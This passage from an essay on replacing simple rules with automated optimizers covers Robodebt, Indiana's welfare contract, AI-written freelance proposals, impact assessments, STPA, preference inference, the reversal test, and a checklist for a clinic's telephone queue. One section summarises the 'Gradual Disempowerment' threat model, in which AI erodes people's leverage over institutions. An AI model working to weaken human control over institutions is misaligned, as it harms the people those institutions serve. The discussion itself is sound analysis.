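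The experiment used a single drive, and a real police force would presumably settle the definition before issuing fines. Even then, the old penalties may no longer make sense. Surden explains that economists measure a law's deterrent effect by multiplying the penalty by the chance that an offender has to pay it. If the fine is £100 and police catch one speeding offence in 500, each offence costs the driver 20 pence on average. A camera that catches every offence raises that to £100. Legislators who were content with the old level of deterrence could reduce the fine to 20 pence, but they would first have to notice that the camera had multiplied the average penalty per offence by 500.

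Hartzog and colleagues propose instead that when a police force automates one stage of enforcement, such as detecting offences, it should keep human work in another, such as deciding whom to punish. They argue that people can then take context into account, and that a society with perfect enforcement would have no room for the kind of justified lawbreaking that Martin Luther King practised. The second argument applies better to protest than to speeding, which kills people. Hartzog and colleagues acknowledge that automated enforcement can deter crime and make punishment more consistent.

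### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's government ran a scheme known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. Much like the invented office, it removed the cost of checking people's benefits, but it also removed most of the checking. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined how the scheme came about.

The Department of Human Services had for years compared the income that people on benefits declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. According to the overview of the commission's report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department picked out the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that didn't explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to say what it had paid and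 when. The department didn't demand money until these checks were done.

In 2015 the department proposed to deal with 866,857 possible overpayments from three earlier financial years, mostly without its officers. At 20,000 files a year, the old method would have taken 43 years. The department would use software to ask people to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software spread their employer-reported income evenly across the fortnights in the period, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from the result.

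Under Australian law, however, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a woman earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half a year, then stops work to study and correctly claims a student benefit for the other half. Her employer reports A$16,900 for the year, and the software spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$650 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates that the government overpaid her by A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was studying. It sends her a bill for A$3,250 and adds a 10 percent penalty, although she owes nothing. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

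People found these debts hard to dispute. The department wanted payslips from up to five years earlier, though its own website had advised people to keep them for six months. It left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. Some people logged on and confirmed that the annual total was right, as it often was, without any warning that the software would average it and bill them.

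In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of files its officers had reviewed in a year. It already had reason to expect inaccurate debts, because only about 40 percent of people had responded in its pilots. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commission's conclusion that about 60 percent of the planned cases would therefore produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

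The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser said averaging by itself couldn't prove a debt. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the debts others still owed. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Some people went without food because of their debts, and some killed themselves.

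Robodebt is a poor example of an optimizer destroying what a simple rule protected. Its software applied income averaging, a crude rule much simpler than the officers' work, and didn't search for a best option. The harm came more from automation and scale than from optimization. Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, often when the person agreed that it matched what they had earned. Averaging did far more damage once the software applied it to anyone who failed to prove it wrong.

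Managers judged the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and that was the only part optimization played. The need for an officer's time was one protection that failed, and legal advice was another. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but officials did not mention it in the proposal that went to Cabinet. A more honest department would have stopped there, but even a dishonest one could not have wronged so many people if an officer had needed to open every file.

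A tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging income couldn't prove them. The department corrected those people's cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. Each appeal could take a person days of work and worry, while each new debt cost the department very little. Hartzog and colleagues warned that under automated law enforcement, people have to use their own time to correct what a government system does in an instant.

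### Applicants whose time was scarce

The effort of making a request also limits how much the public demands of institutions. First come, first served shares out bookings reasonably well when each person can make only one attempt at a time. *Obstructed View*, a 2016 report by New York's attorney general, describes a broker who used software to buy 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in one minute, although the seller claimed to allow only four per customer. Resellers have used similar software to book British driving test slots as soon as they became available, then sold them to learners for several times the official fee. The first-come, first-served rule hadn't changed in either case, but it no longer shared out bookings reasonably well.

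Effort plays a different role in written job applications, where it helps employers judge applicants. Suppose a programmer who has built several online shops can write a good letter about an online shop job in ten minutes, and one who has never built one needs 40. If each is willing to spend at most half an hour to improve their chance of getting the job, only the first will write a good letter. The employer can then treat the letter as evidence of experience, even if it contains no facts she can check. Economists call this a signal. Employers presumably asked for letters to find out what applicants had done, and the signal from the time spent writing them was a useful side effect.

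Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short coding jobs with a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before AI writing tools became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who sent tailored proposals had spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job. After the tools became common, tailoring improved a worker's chances much less and no longer predicted who would finish the work.

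Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and removed the written signal from it. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. One reason is that able workers tended to charge more, which hurt them when employers could compare little except prices. A worker's record on the site was a poor substitute for the signal, since the characteristics employers could see explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Removing the signal mainly changed who got the work, since wages fell by 5 percent and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent.

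Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effects of a button that Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members in April 2023, which wrote a tailored cover letter for them. Nearly two-thirds of those members used it at least once, and most sent the letters with little or no editing. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters that people wrote without the button, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Experienced employers changed their behaviour most.

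Employers turned to workers' reputation scores instead, and the correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22 percent. This favours people with a work history on the site over newcomers. But the people whose letters had been the least tailored improved them the most, and some of them may have been good programmers who wrote poor English. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired or what they paid, though their data end in September 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month before the button appeared, so the button may not have caused the whole decline. Both papers study the same website, and letters may matter more or less in other kinds of hiring.

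Personal AI agents, which can fill in forms and make bookings for their owners, extend the problem to almost any rule that relies on effort. An agent can watch a clinic's booking page all night, so patients who have one will get the appointments. Once everyone has one, the appointments will go to the patients with the fastest software. That might still be fairer than booking by telephone, which favours patients who are well enough to keep redialling at eight in the morning.

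Agents could also help people challenge automated decisions. Someone with a Robodebt letter could have asked an agent to find the old payslips and write the reply, which would have reduced the imbalance between the department's effort and theirs. But an office that receives a hundred times as many appeals will probably automate reading them, and then nobody there may know what is in them.

### When Indiana took its caseworkers off individual cases

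In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract, worth more than a billion dollars, with a group of companies led by IBM. The companies took over the processing of applications for food stamps, cash aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes the contract in *Automating Inequality* (2018).

Before the contract, a family had its own caseworker at a county office, who knew its circumstances and could phone about a missing document. Under the contract, about 1,500 state employees moved to a private company. Call centre staff took whichever task came next on the screen, so nobody followed a case from beginning to end. Applicants sent their documents to a central office, and they could lose their benefits for "failure to cooperate" if a page went missing or they missed a telephone interview.

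Omega Young, who had cancer, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid in 2008 because she was in hospital. She had called to say so, but the state cut off her benefits anyway. She died on March 1, 2009, and won her appeal the next day. A caseworker who knew her could have rescheduled the appointment in a few minutes. This would not have required an exception to any policy, because no state policy denied people treatment for being in hospital.

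Over three years, Indiana turned down more than a million applications, 54 percent more than in the previous three. Some of the increase was probably due to the recession, which led more people to apply. But Eubanks also describes targets that rewarded fast decisions, including refusals, so call-centre workers could meet them by rejecting an incomplete application and telling the person to apply again. The governor, Mitch Daniels, who had championed the project, cancelled the contract in October 2009, and the state brought back more face-to-face help.

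Besides processing forms, the old caseworkers noticed when a file didn't fit the person, could explain a decision to the person it affected, and could refuse to close a case they thought was wrong. These checks work only if staff have some authority. Robodebt's officers noticed the errors early, but a whistleblower said that officers "are not allowed to check" the automated results against evidence people had already provided, according to a passage from the commission's report quoted by Self Employed Australia. During 2016, officials briefed the minister on record numbers of reviews but left out the staff's concerns.

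Daniels wanted caseworkers to have less control because he regarded the old agency as wasteful and corrupt, and some of its staff had helped outsiders steal benefits. A caseworker who is free to bend a rule for a patient in hospital can use the same freedom to help a friend.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues apply a similar argument to whole societies. They argue that governments and companies serve people as well as they do partly because of deliberate control, such as elections and consumers' choices, and partly because these institutions need people to do their work. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who are willing to shoot. Nobody created income tax to make governments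 care about schools, so that effect would be an unstated good on a very large scale.

AI could weaken people's position without seizing power or disobeying anyone, if it comes to do most of this work better and more cheaply. Each company or government department would then have a reason to replace people, and any that refused might fall behind its competitors. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. People's deliberate control over institutions may weaken too, because citizens who earn little and whose cooperation nobody needs have less to bargain with. Losses in one area can lead to losses in another, for instance if companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence the government.

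Critics reply that people hold power through votes and property as well as through others' need for their labour. They add that an AI system that faithfully served its owner could warn her when an institution was neglecting her interests and help her organize against it. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that votes and property rights would keep protecting people, since both depend on courts, officials and police, whose work AI could also take over. Spending on retired people may also depend on workers' support, since retired people have children who work and most workers expect to grow old.

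Oil states offer a rough historical comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much. Many are dictatorships. Norway is one of the world's most stable democracies, but it was already a democracy when it found oil, so the order of events may matter a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether oil generally hinders democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no tendency for oil to make them less democratic. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the data and found that oil did hinder democracy from the 1970s on, when governments began taking much more of the revenue that had gone to foreign companies. That fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but even oil states need soldiers, police and clerks, so they can't show what would happen to a government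 that needed nobody.

The argument is easier to support for a single office than for a civilization. Within three years, Indiana's applicants lost something when people who knew them stopped handling their cases. A similar loss across a whole society would take longer and give voters more chances to object, as Indiana's voters did.

### Who loses when effort and discretion decide

When offices rely on applicants' effort, the people who give up are often those the service exists for. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of local American government offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. The closures made applying harder, and the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16 percent. The decline was largest among people with little education and those with moderately severe conditions.

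Whether requiring effort selects the right applicants depends on who finds the effort easy. On Freelancer.com, effort picked out the better workers because a good programmer can write a relevant proposal faster than a bad one. Long benefit forms work against the people the benefit is meant to help, because a sick person with little schooling finds them harder than a healthy graduate does. Software that makes applying easier could therefore make it harder for employers to identify good workers, while helping welfare offices reach the people who need benefits.

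People can also use discretion to discriminate. In Florida, the fine for speeding jumps once a driver is a certain amount over the limit, and highway patrol officers often write down a speed just below that point as a favour. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found that officers were less likely to do this for minority drivers than for white ones, and estimated that 42 percent of the officers discriminated. A camera would have recorded everyone's real speed, so minority drivers would no longer have paid more than white drivers for the same offence, but nobody would have received the discount.

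## How to list what the old rule protects before replacing it

To judge whether to replace its officers' discretion with speed cameras, a police force needs to know about both the discounts and the discrimination, neither of which appears in the traffic code. Before replacing a simple rule with an optimizer, an organization can look for such effects by taking the following steps.

1. Watch the rule in use and write down what people actually do, including the ways they get round it.
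2. List the facts the rule uses, and the facts it ignores that the new system would use.
3. Go through the six ways a simple rule can protect something: it ignores information, leaves slack, lets decisions vary, costs effort, is easy to check, or involves people who can refuse. Write down what each one protects here, and for whom.
4. Ask who would lose from the change. Look for people who never complain now because the rule works for them.
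5. Measure how those people fare today on outcomes that the new objective leaves out. Break the results down by group, and look at the worst cases as well as the averages.
6. Replay past cases through the new system and compare its decisions with the old ones.
7. Do a shadow run, a period in which the new system makes decisions that staff record and compare but do not act on.
8. Mark each good as keep, replace or drop, and make a named person responsible for it.

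"Keep" means the new system must protect the good. "Replace" means the organization will provide it in some other way, and "drop" means the organization has decided it isn't worth protecting.

If an organization starts measuring before it lists what the old rule protects, it will measure whatever its records contain. A telephone system logs how long each caller waited, but not whether the caller had to leave work to call. The clinic will investigate that only if someone has listed it.

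### Watching the rule in use

Suppose the clinic's manual says receptionists answer calls in order. Someone who sits with them for a week may find that this isn't quite true. One receptionist recognizes a dying patient's number and picks up that call first. Another notices when callers struggle to explain themselves and calls them back after the rush. A software company that worked from the manual would remove both practices without knowing they existed.

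Official records tend to leave out this kind of work. In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of the AI systems its departments use. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that they described the technology but systematically obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty needed to run it. The study did not include visits to the offices, so it can't show how much discretion staff use, but a planner who relied on such a register would miss most of it.

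Observation also misses things. Watching an office during a quiet week in June doesn't show how it copes with a flu outbreak, and an observer can't see the patients who have stopped ringing. People may also behave differently when someone is watching, as the Hawthorne researchers found, and staff may hide a workaround that breaks the rules. An observer who has no say in staff appraisals will probably learn more.

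Software engineers often run into the same difficulty when they replace old programs. Hyrum's law, named after the engineer Hyrum Wright, is the observation that once a program has enough users, everything it visibly does will have someone relying on it, whatever its makers promised. Suppose a program has always listed patients alphabetically, although its documentation doesn't specify an order. A clerk who finds names by scrolling to the right letter can no longer do so if a new version sorts by patient number.

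Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that in all kinds of systems, not only software, people complain when something they rely on stops working, usually quickly. He adds that users can force engineers to keep behaviour the engineers would rather drop.

Characterization tests let programmers find some of these changes before users do. The programmers run the old program on many inputs and record what it does, right or wrong. They then run the new program on the same inputs, and a person decides whether each difference matters. The clinic could do this with last month's calls, listing each one that the software would have answered in a different place.

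The tests catch changes that nobody expected, but only in the outputs someone recorded. The call log shows the order of calls but not the reassurance a caller gets from hearing that he is third in line. If the queue were reordered, the tests would also flag nearly every call on a busy morning, so the clinic would still need a way to tell which differences harm people.

### Asking who would lose

People rarely complain about a rule that protects them. The clinic's complaints file probably contains many letters from people who waited 20 minutes to ask a quick question, and none from the patient with the long call, because he got his turn. If the manager plans the new system from that file, she will hear only from the people it would help.

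She can correct for this by asking, for each fact the new system would use, who would do badly on it. People who would do badly on call length include those who need an interpreter, are hard of hearing, have several illnesses or are upset. She can then ring some of them and ask how they use the telephone line now.

Value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and other researchers began developing in the 1990s, extends the search to people who never use the system but are affected by it. Designers list these indirect stakeholders along with the users, ask both groups what matters to them, and check how each technical feature would help or hinder those things. At the clinic, indirect stakeholders might include a pharmacist who sees the patients who gave up on the telephone. The method depends on what people can tell an interviewer, so it can miss a benefit nobody has noticed. It also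 doesn't settle what to do when two groups want opposite things.

Another method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), comes from safety engineering. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which can include a loss of fairness or reputation as well as physical damage (*E-LENS*, 2025). Analysts then map who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each instruction could lead to a loss. The standard version of the method covers four cases: the instruction is missing, it is given when it is harmful, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or ends too soon.

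For the clinic, take the instruction "answer this caller next".

- If the software never gives it for a long call, the patient never gets through.
- If it gives it for a routine question while someone with chest pain is waiting, the delay could be dangerous.
- If it gives it too late, the day's appointments may have gone by the time the patient gets through.
- If the receptionist ends the call too soon because she has a target to meet, the patient may not get round to the real reason he rang.

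The third of these is easy to overlook because it involves the appointment book as well as the telephone. STPA is good at finding problems that arise between parts of a system when each part works as intended. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google's own estimate, made in hindsight, was that knowing about the defects they found from the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents." But the method starts from a list of losses, so if nobody thinks to list the slow caller's place in the queue, the analysts won't look for ways it could be lost.

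### How well organizations assess the effects of new systems

Many governments already use a form for this purpose, the algorithmic impact assessment, in which officials answer questions about a planned system and its likely effects. According to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Canada has required one since April 2019 and uses the answers to score the system's level of risk.

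The questions on the form strongly influence what people find. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 university students played the staff of a company with a new video chatbot. Each team filled in one of three real forms, from Microsoft, the Canadian government or a council of American federal technology officials. Afterwards, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, all of whom had used Microsoft's form. Several who had used the American form became worried about children, a topic only that form asked about.

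No group did the exercise without a form, so talking in teams may explain some of the change. The students also lacked the experience of staff in an office about to change. Even so, the new concerns matched the questions, which suggests that officials who want to find unstated goods should ask about them on the form. The section headings in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) cover the reasons for automation, the algorithm, the decision, the data and consultations, but not the procedure that the system will replace.

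Officials find the forms useful but hard to complete. Australia tested a draft with volunteers from 21 government agencies in late 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations* reports that nearly two-thirds of survey respondents said the draft had helped them find risks their existing processes would have missed. The most common difficulty was judging the risks, and participants said that officers "don't know what they don't know". The agencies reported 43 assessments. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, 22 of these stopped after the first three of 11 sections and none completed the full process.

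Under the Australian draft, an officer who rated every risk as low could stop after section 3. This saves work on harmless projects, but an officer who doesn't know what the old rule protected will probably rate the risk of losing it as low and stop there. Some organizations also have an incentive to choose a low rating, as the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found in the Dutch government. The 70 organizations it examined reported 433 AI systems and said they had not weighed the risks against the opportunities for more than half of them.

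Older kinds of impact assessment, such as regulatory and environmental assessments, have similar weaknesses. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of the research, found that officials often do the minimum and start late. By then the organization may have signed a contract and promised the savings. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* adds that the developers and users of an algorithmic system usually assess it themselves, and that the assessment can't stop a launch on its own.

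### Replaying old cases and running the system in shadow

Replaying past cases is easy for a telephone queue, because the clinic's log shows when each call arrived and how long it took. A programmer can work out when the software would have answered each one. Suppose that, on a day with 100 calls, the 90 quick callers would each have waited 5 minutes less and the ten with long calls would have waited an average of 25 minutes more. The overall average wait would fall by 2 minutes, so the clinic would see the harm to the ten callers only if it looked at the two groups separately.

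Even a group's average can hide a serious case. The ten long callers would also average 25 extra minutes if nine of them waited 10 minutes longer and one waited 160 minutes longer. The clinic therefore needs to look at the longest waits within each group and find out who had them.

A replay is less reliable when the old decisions determined what the records contain. For example, a council testing a new formula for emergency grants has no record of how rejected applicants would have fared with a grant. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use the results of past decisions to estimate the results of different ones. In a simple case, officers approved 100 of 1,000 similar applicants, and the formula would approve all 1,000. Analysts can let each of the 100 represent ten applicants, provided the officers' choices were unrelated to how well each applicant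 would do with a grant. If the officers had approved none, the analysts would have no grant results from which to make an estimate.

A shadow run, which hospitals call a silent trial, tests the system on new cases as they arrive. *The silent trial* shows why one can be worth running. Researchers had built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when they ran it silently on new patients. The new patients differed in age and in the balance of left and right kidneys, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

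At the clinic, a shadow run would show whether the software can predict the length of today's calls from today's records. It can't show how people would react to the results, because they don't see them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation that hid the AI's output from radiologists and other doctors. This protected patients from unintended delays, but the evaluation therefore couldn't show whether doctors would become careless about the X-rays the software ranked last.

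Hospitals also have no agreed way to run such trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI in use, cites a finding that no formal guidance exists and that researchers report the results in very different ways.

### The list for a clinic's telephone queue

The table below applies the steps to the clinic. In this example, a recording tells callers their place in line, two receptionists answer the calls, and patients book the day's appointments as they get through. Another clinic might reasonably choose different marks.

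| Good | How the queue protects it | Measure | Mark and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turn for callers with long calls | Ignores how long a call will take | Longest 5 percent of waits and number of callers who hang up, by call length | Keep: reception manager |
| Equal treatment whatever a patient's record contains | Ignores age, language and medical history | Average and longest waits by age, disability and need for an interpreter | Keep: practice manager |
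| A chance of an appointment today | Lets early callers book before appointments run out | Same-day appointments per 100 callers, by call length | Replace: senior doctor |
| Cover when a receptionist is ill | Leaves slack, because reaching an acceptable average wait takes two receptionists | Waits on days when one is absent | Keep: practice manager |
| A fresh start on the next call | Carries no judgement over from earlier calls | Patients whose calls the software overestimates three times in a row | Replace: data manager |
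| Fewer trivial calls | Costs every caller time | Calls per patient each month, by reason | Drop: senior doctor |
| Knowing one's place in line | Lets callers hear the number ahead of them fall | Callers whose place gets worse while they wait, and a survey on fairness | Replace: patient representative |
| Help out of turn in an emergency | Lets a receptionist decide to break the order | Calls taken out of turn each week, and why | Keep: senior receptionist |
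| Long calls spread through the morning | Takes calls in whatever mixture they arrive | Long calls in the last half-hour, and how late staff finish | Replace: reception manager |

The chance of getting an appointment may matter more to patients than anything else on the list. If the software makes a man wait 40 minutes longer, he may also miss out on an appointment, because the quick callers who overtook him have booked the last ones. The telephone log doesn't show this, so somebody has to match the log with the appointment book.

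Spare staff time is at risk even though the software doesn't decide how many people the clinic employs. If the software reduces the average wait, the manager can let one of the two receptionists go and report the same average as before, but then nobody answers the telephone when the remaining receptionist is ill.

The clinic in the table deliberately stops discouraging trivial calls. Waiting on hold puts off some people with unimportant questions, but it may also put off those who most need help, as a long benefit form may. Writing the decision down lets the clinic review it if the number of calls doubles.

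Each good on the list needs an owner with the power to delay the launch. Louisville's school district knew where to expect late buses and opened its schools on schedule anyway. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that studies of medical AI repeatedly describe a need for clear ownership, but that there is little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor or retire their models.

### Inferring what people value from how they have left things

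*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to automate part of this search. It starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If Alice asks a robot to go to a door and there is an unbroken vase in the way, the robot can infer, without being told, that she has been walking round the vase and would like it to stay whole.

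The robot considers many possible sets of preferences and works out how probable each would make the room it sees:

probability of the room, given the preferences = sum of the probabilities, given those preferences, of every past that could have produced it

It then chooses the most probable preferences, given the state of the room and how likely each set of preferences seemed beforehand. Suppose that each time Alice crosses the room, she always walks round the vase if she cares about it, and is equally likely to walk round it or through it if she doesn't. After one crossing, an unbroken vase doubles the odds that she cares, and after ten it multiplies the original odds by 1,024.

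Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. Their robot avoided the vase, and when it found apples in a basket near some trees, it picked more apples without being told to. It also used up a battery to keep a toy train running, because the starting scene suggested that Alice had done the same. A robot that avoided changing anything would have let the train stop.

The robot also made two mistakes that matter for unstated goods. In one test it gave carpets a small positive value, because most of the routes to Alice's door happened to cross them. A planner could similarly take a side effect of an old rule for something people wanted. In another test the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The robot concluded that it didn't matter and broke it. (When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice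 had started, it considered routes that passed the vase and left it alone.)

The more basic limit is that the method assumes people produced what they value. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen, which people need although no one put it in the atmosphere. The slow caller's place in the queue is similar. The queue was a factory setting, so its existence is weak evidence of how much anyone values it. The evidence would be stronger at a clinic that had tried other arrangements and kept going back to the queue.

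Later work has made the idea more practical without removing that limit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as one of many kinds of evidence about what people want, along with more direct ones such as rewarding or punishing a robot. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, 2021) replaced the exhaustive list of possible pasts with learned models that work backwards from the present. In a physics simulator, their program reproduced a skill after seeing a single moment of it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026) consider people who are still learning how to get what they want. They prove that some methods can infer these people's preferences under certain conditions, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. Patients would still be learning to use a new telephone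 system in its first months, so their early behaviour could be a poor guide to what they value.

### What the list would still miss

The earlier cases suggest where this checklist would work, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Prussian officials who asked the villagers would have learned about the fodder and firewood in an afternoon. Replaying past liver offers by age would probably have shown the shift towards older patients. In Louisville, the drivers and coordinators could have filled in much of the list themselves.

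A list of what the old rule protects helps people who would otherwise destroy those things unknowingly, but it doesn't restrain people who know and go ahead anyway. It would have made little difference to Robodebt's officials, who had already kept a legal warning out of their proposal to the Cabinet.

Benefits and harms that appear only after people adapt are harder to find. Suppose a patient with ten minutes of business learns that the clinic's software puts short calls first. He makes five two-minute calls, and each is answered before the longer calls of people who ring once. If enough patients do this, the clinic handles far more calls, and the people who don't know the trick wait longest. A replay of last month's log can't show this because the log contains his single ten-minute call, and a shadow run can't because nobody's place in line has changed yet.

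Replaying old posts through X's ranked feed could likewise have shown that ranking favoured angrier ones, but not which accounts people would start to follow or how newspapers would change their headlines. Planners can predict some of these changes by asking what someone who understood the new system would do to get the most from it. Receptionists, who have heard many excuses for jumping the queue, may be good at this. Other changes will appear only in live use, and a pilot can end before people have learned how to use the system to their advantage.

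The clinic can also estimate how complete its list is by having two teams make lists separately, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 goods, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's goods, so it probably found about half of all there are, which puts the total at about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four are still missing. The estimate will be too low if some goods are hard for everyone to see, as unstated goods often are. Two teams of managers would probably miss the same ones, so one team should include patients or junior staff.

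A proper test of the whole procedure would compare what went wrong in offices that used it before a change with what went wrong in offices that did not. Such evidence is scarce even for well-established methods. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute, a British research body, found little evidence on whether measures to govern AI achieve their aims. Officials tend to count completed assessments rather than track what happened to the people affected.

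### Status quo bias and the reversal test

Making this list can also stall reform, because there is always another group to interview, and somebody who profits from the old rule can keep asking for more study. Delay also harms people. If the new software would save an average of 2 minutes for each of 200 callers a day, patients would spend an extra 400 hours on hold during a study that takes 60 working days. Morison's naval gunners would have kept missing their targets while a committee listed the old method's benefits.

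People also tend to prefer what they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey that asked two groups of California electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose what they had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose what they had and 5.8 percent chose the better service at its higher price. The two groups may have had different needs, but Bostrom and Ord note that further experiments have ruled out many explanations other than bias for results like these.

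"The Reversal Test" proposes a way to detect status quo bias, developed for a debate about enhancing human intelligence. When people object to changing some quantity in one direction, the test is to ask them whether changing it in the other direction would also make things worse. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present value happens to be the best one nearby. That would be a coincidence, so they need to explain it. If they can't, they probably have status quo bias.

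Suppose a school district leaves 15 minutes between bus runs, and its managers oppose both 12 minutes and 18. Somebody may have chosen 15 long ago because it was a round number, so the managers should have to explain why it is right. They might be able to if they have weighed the harm late buses cause against the cost of idle ones.

The test is less damaging to someone who defends a telephone queue. The clinic's software could give call length any weight. At zero it answers in order of arrival, a positive weight moves short calls forward, and a negative one moves long calls forward. A defender of the queue can oppose both changes for a good reason: at exactly zero, nobody needs to estimate how long a call will take, and callers can check their place. Even a small weight in either direction would lose both advantages. Simple rules often have advantages that any small departure would remove,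 while the settings inside them, such as the gap between buses, usually don't. Bostrom and Ord also say that the test gives a less definite answer for very large changes, and replacing a rule is often a large change.

Bostrom and Ord also consider the reply that the burden of switching may outweigh the benefits, as it might if the United States went metric. The families in Boston who had arranged their work around school hours could have made this argument. Another reply is that the change is risky. Bostrom and Ord answer that uncertainty alone is no reason to avoid change, because unexpected effects can be good as well as bad, and what matters is which are larger on average.

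That answer is weaker when an optimizer replaces the old rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives a reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones among goods that the objective omits and that compete with it. For other omitted goods, the defender of the old rule should have to show why bad surprises are more likely.

Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test accounts for the cost of changing. In the bus example, suppose roadworks add 5 minutes to every run and the district lengthens the gaps from 15 minutes to 20 to compensate. When the roadworks end, drivers have 5 more spare minutes than they had before the work began. If the district would then leave the gaps at 20, even though shortening them would be easy, its earlier refusal to go above 15 was probably bias.

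### How much effort to spend

A reasonable way to avoid paralysis is to put more effort into the list when the change would be harder to undo. Canada does something similar. Its rules on automated decisions require departments to take precautions in proportion to a system's impact, which is rated at one of four levels, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

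The time spent on the list should depend on how hard the change is to reverse. A clinic that can restore its old queue within hours might spend a few days on its list, replay a month of calls and start. It would learn more from a cautious launch than from a second month of interviews. Indiana couldn't restore its caseworkers' knowledge of families by cancelling a contract, so months of watching and asking would have been worth the delay. A forester should be even more careful, because the trees take eighty years to mature.

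The clinic has to consider changes in people as well as software. X's users could turn ranking off in a second, but they would still be following the accounts they had found through it. If the clinic's patients have learned to split their calls, or an experienced receptionist has left, the old queue won't work as it did. For each good on the list, a planner can therefore ask how much of it would still be missing a month after the organization went back to the old rule. Goods that would come back on their own need little study before the launch.

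Setting a deadline for listing what the old rule protects keeps the exercise from becoming an excuse for delay. By that date, anyone who wants to keep the rule has to name something it protects, say who benefits, and offer some evidence. If nobody can, the organization should go ahead with the replacement.

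## How to keep those goods once the optimizer runs

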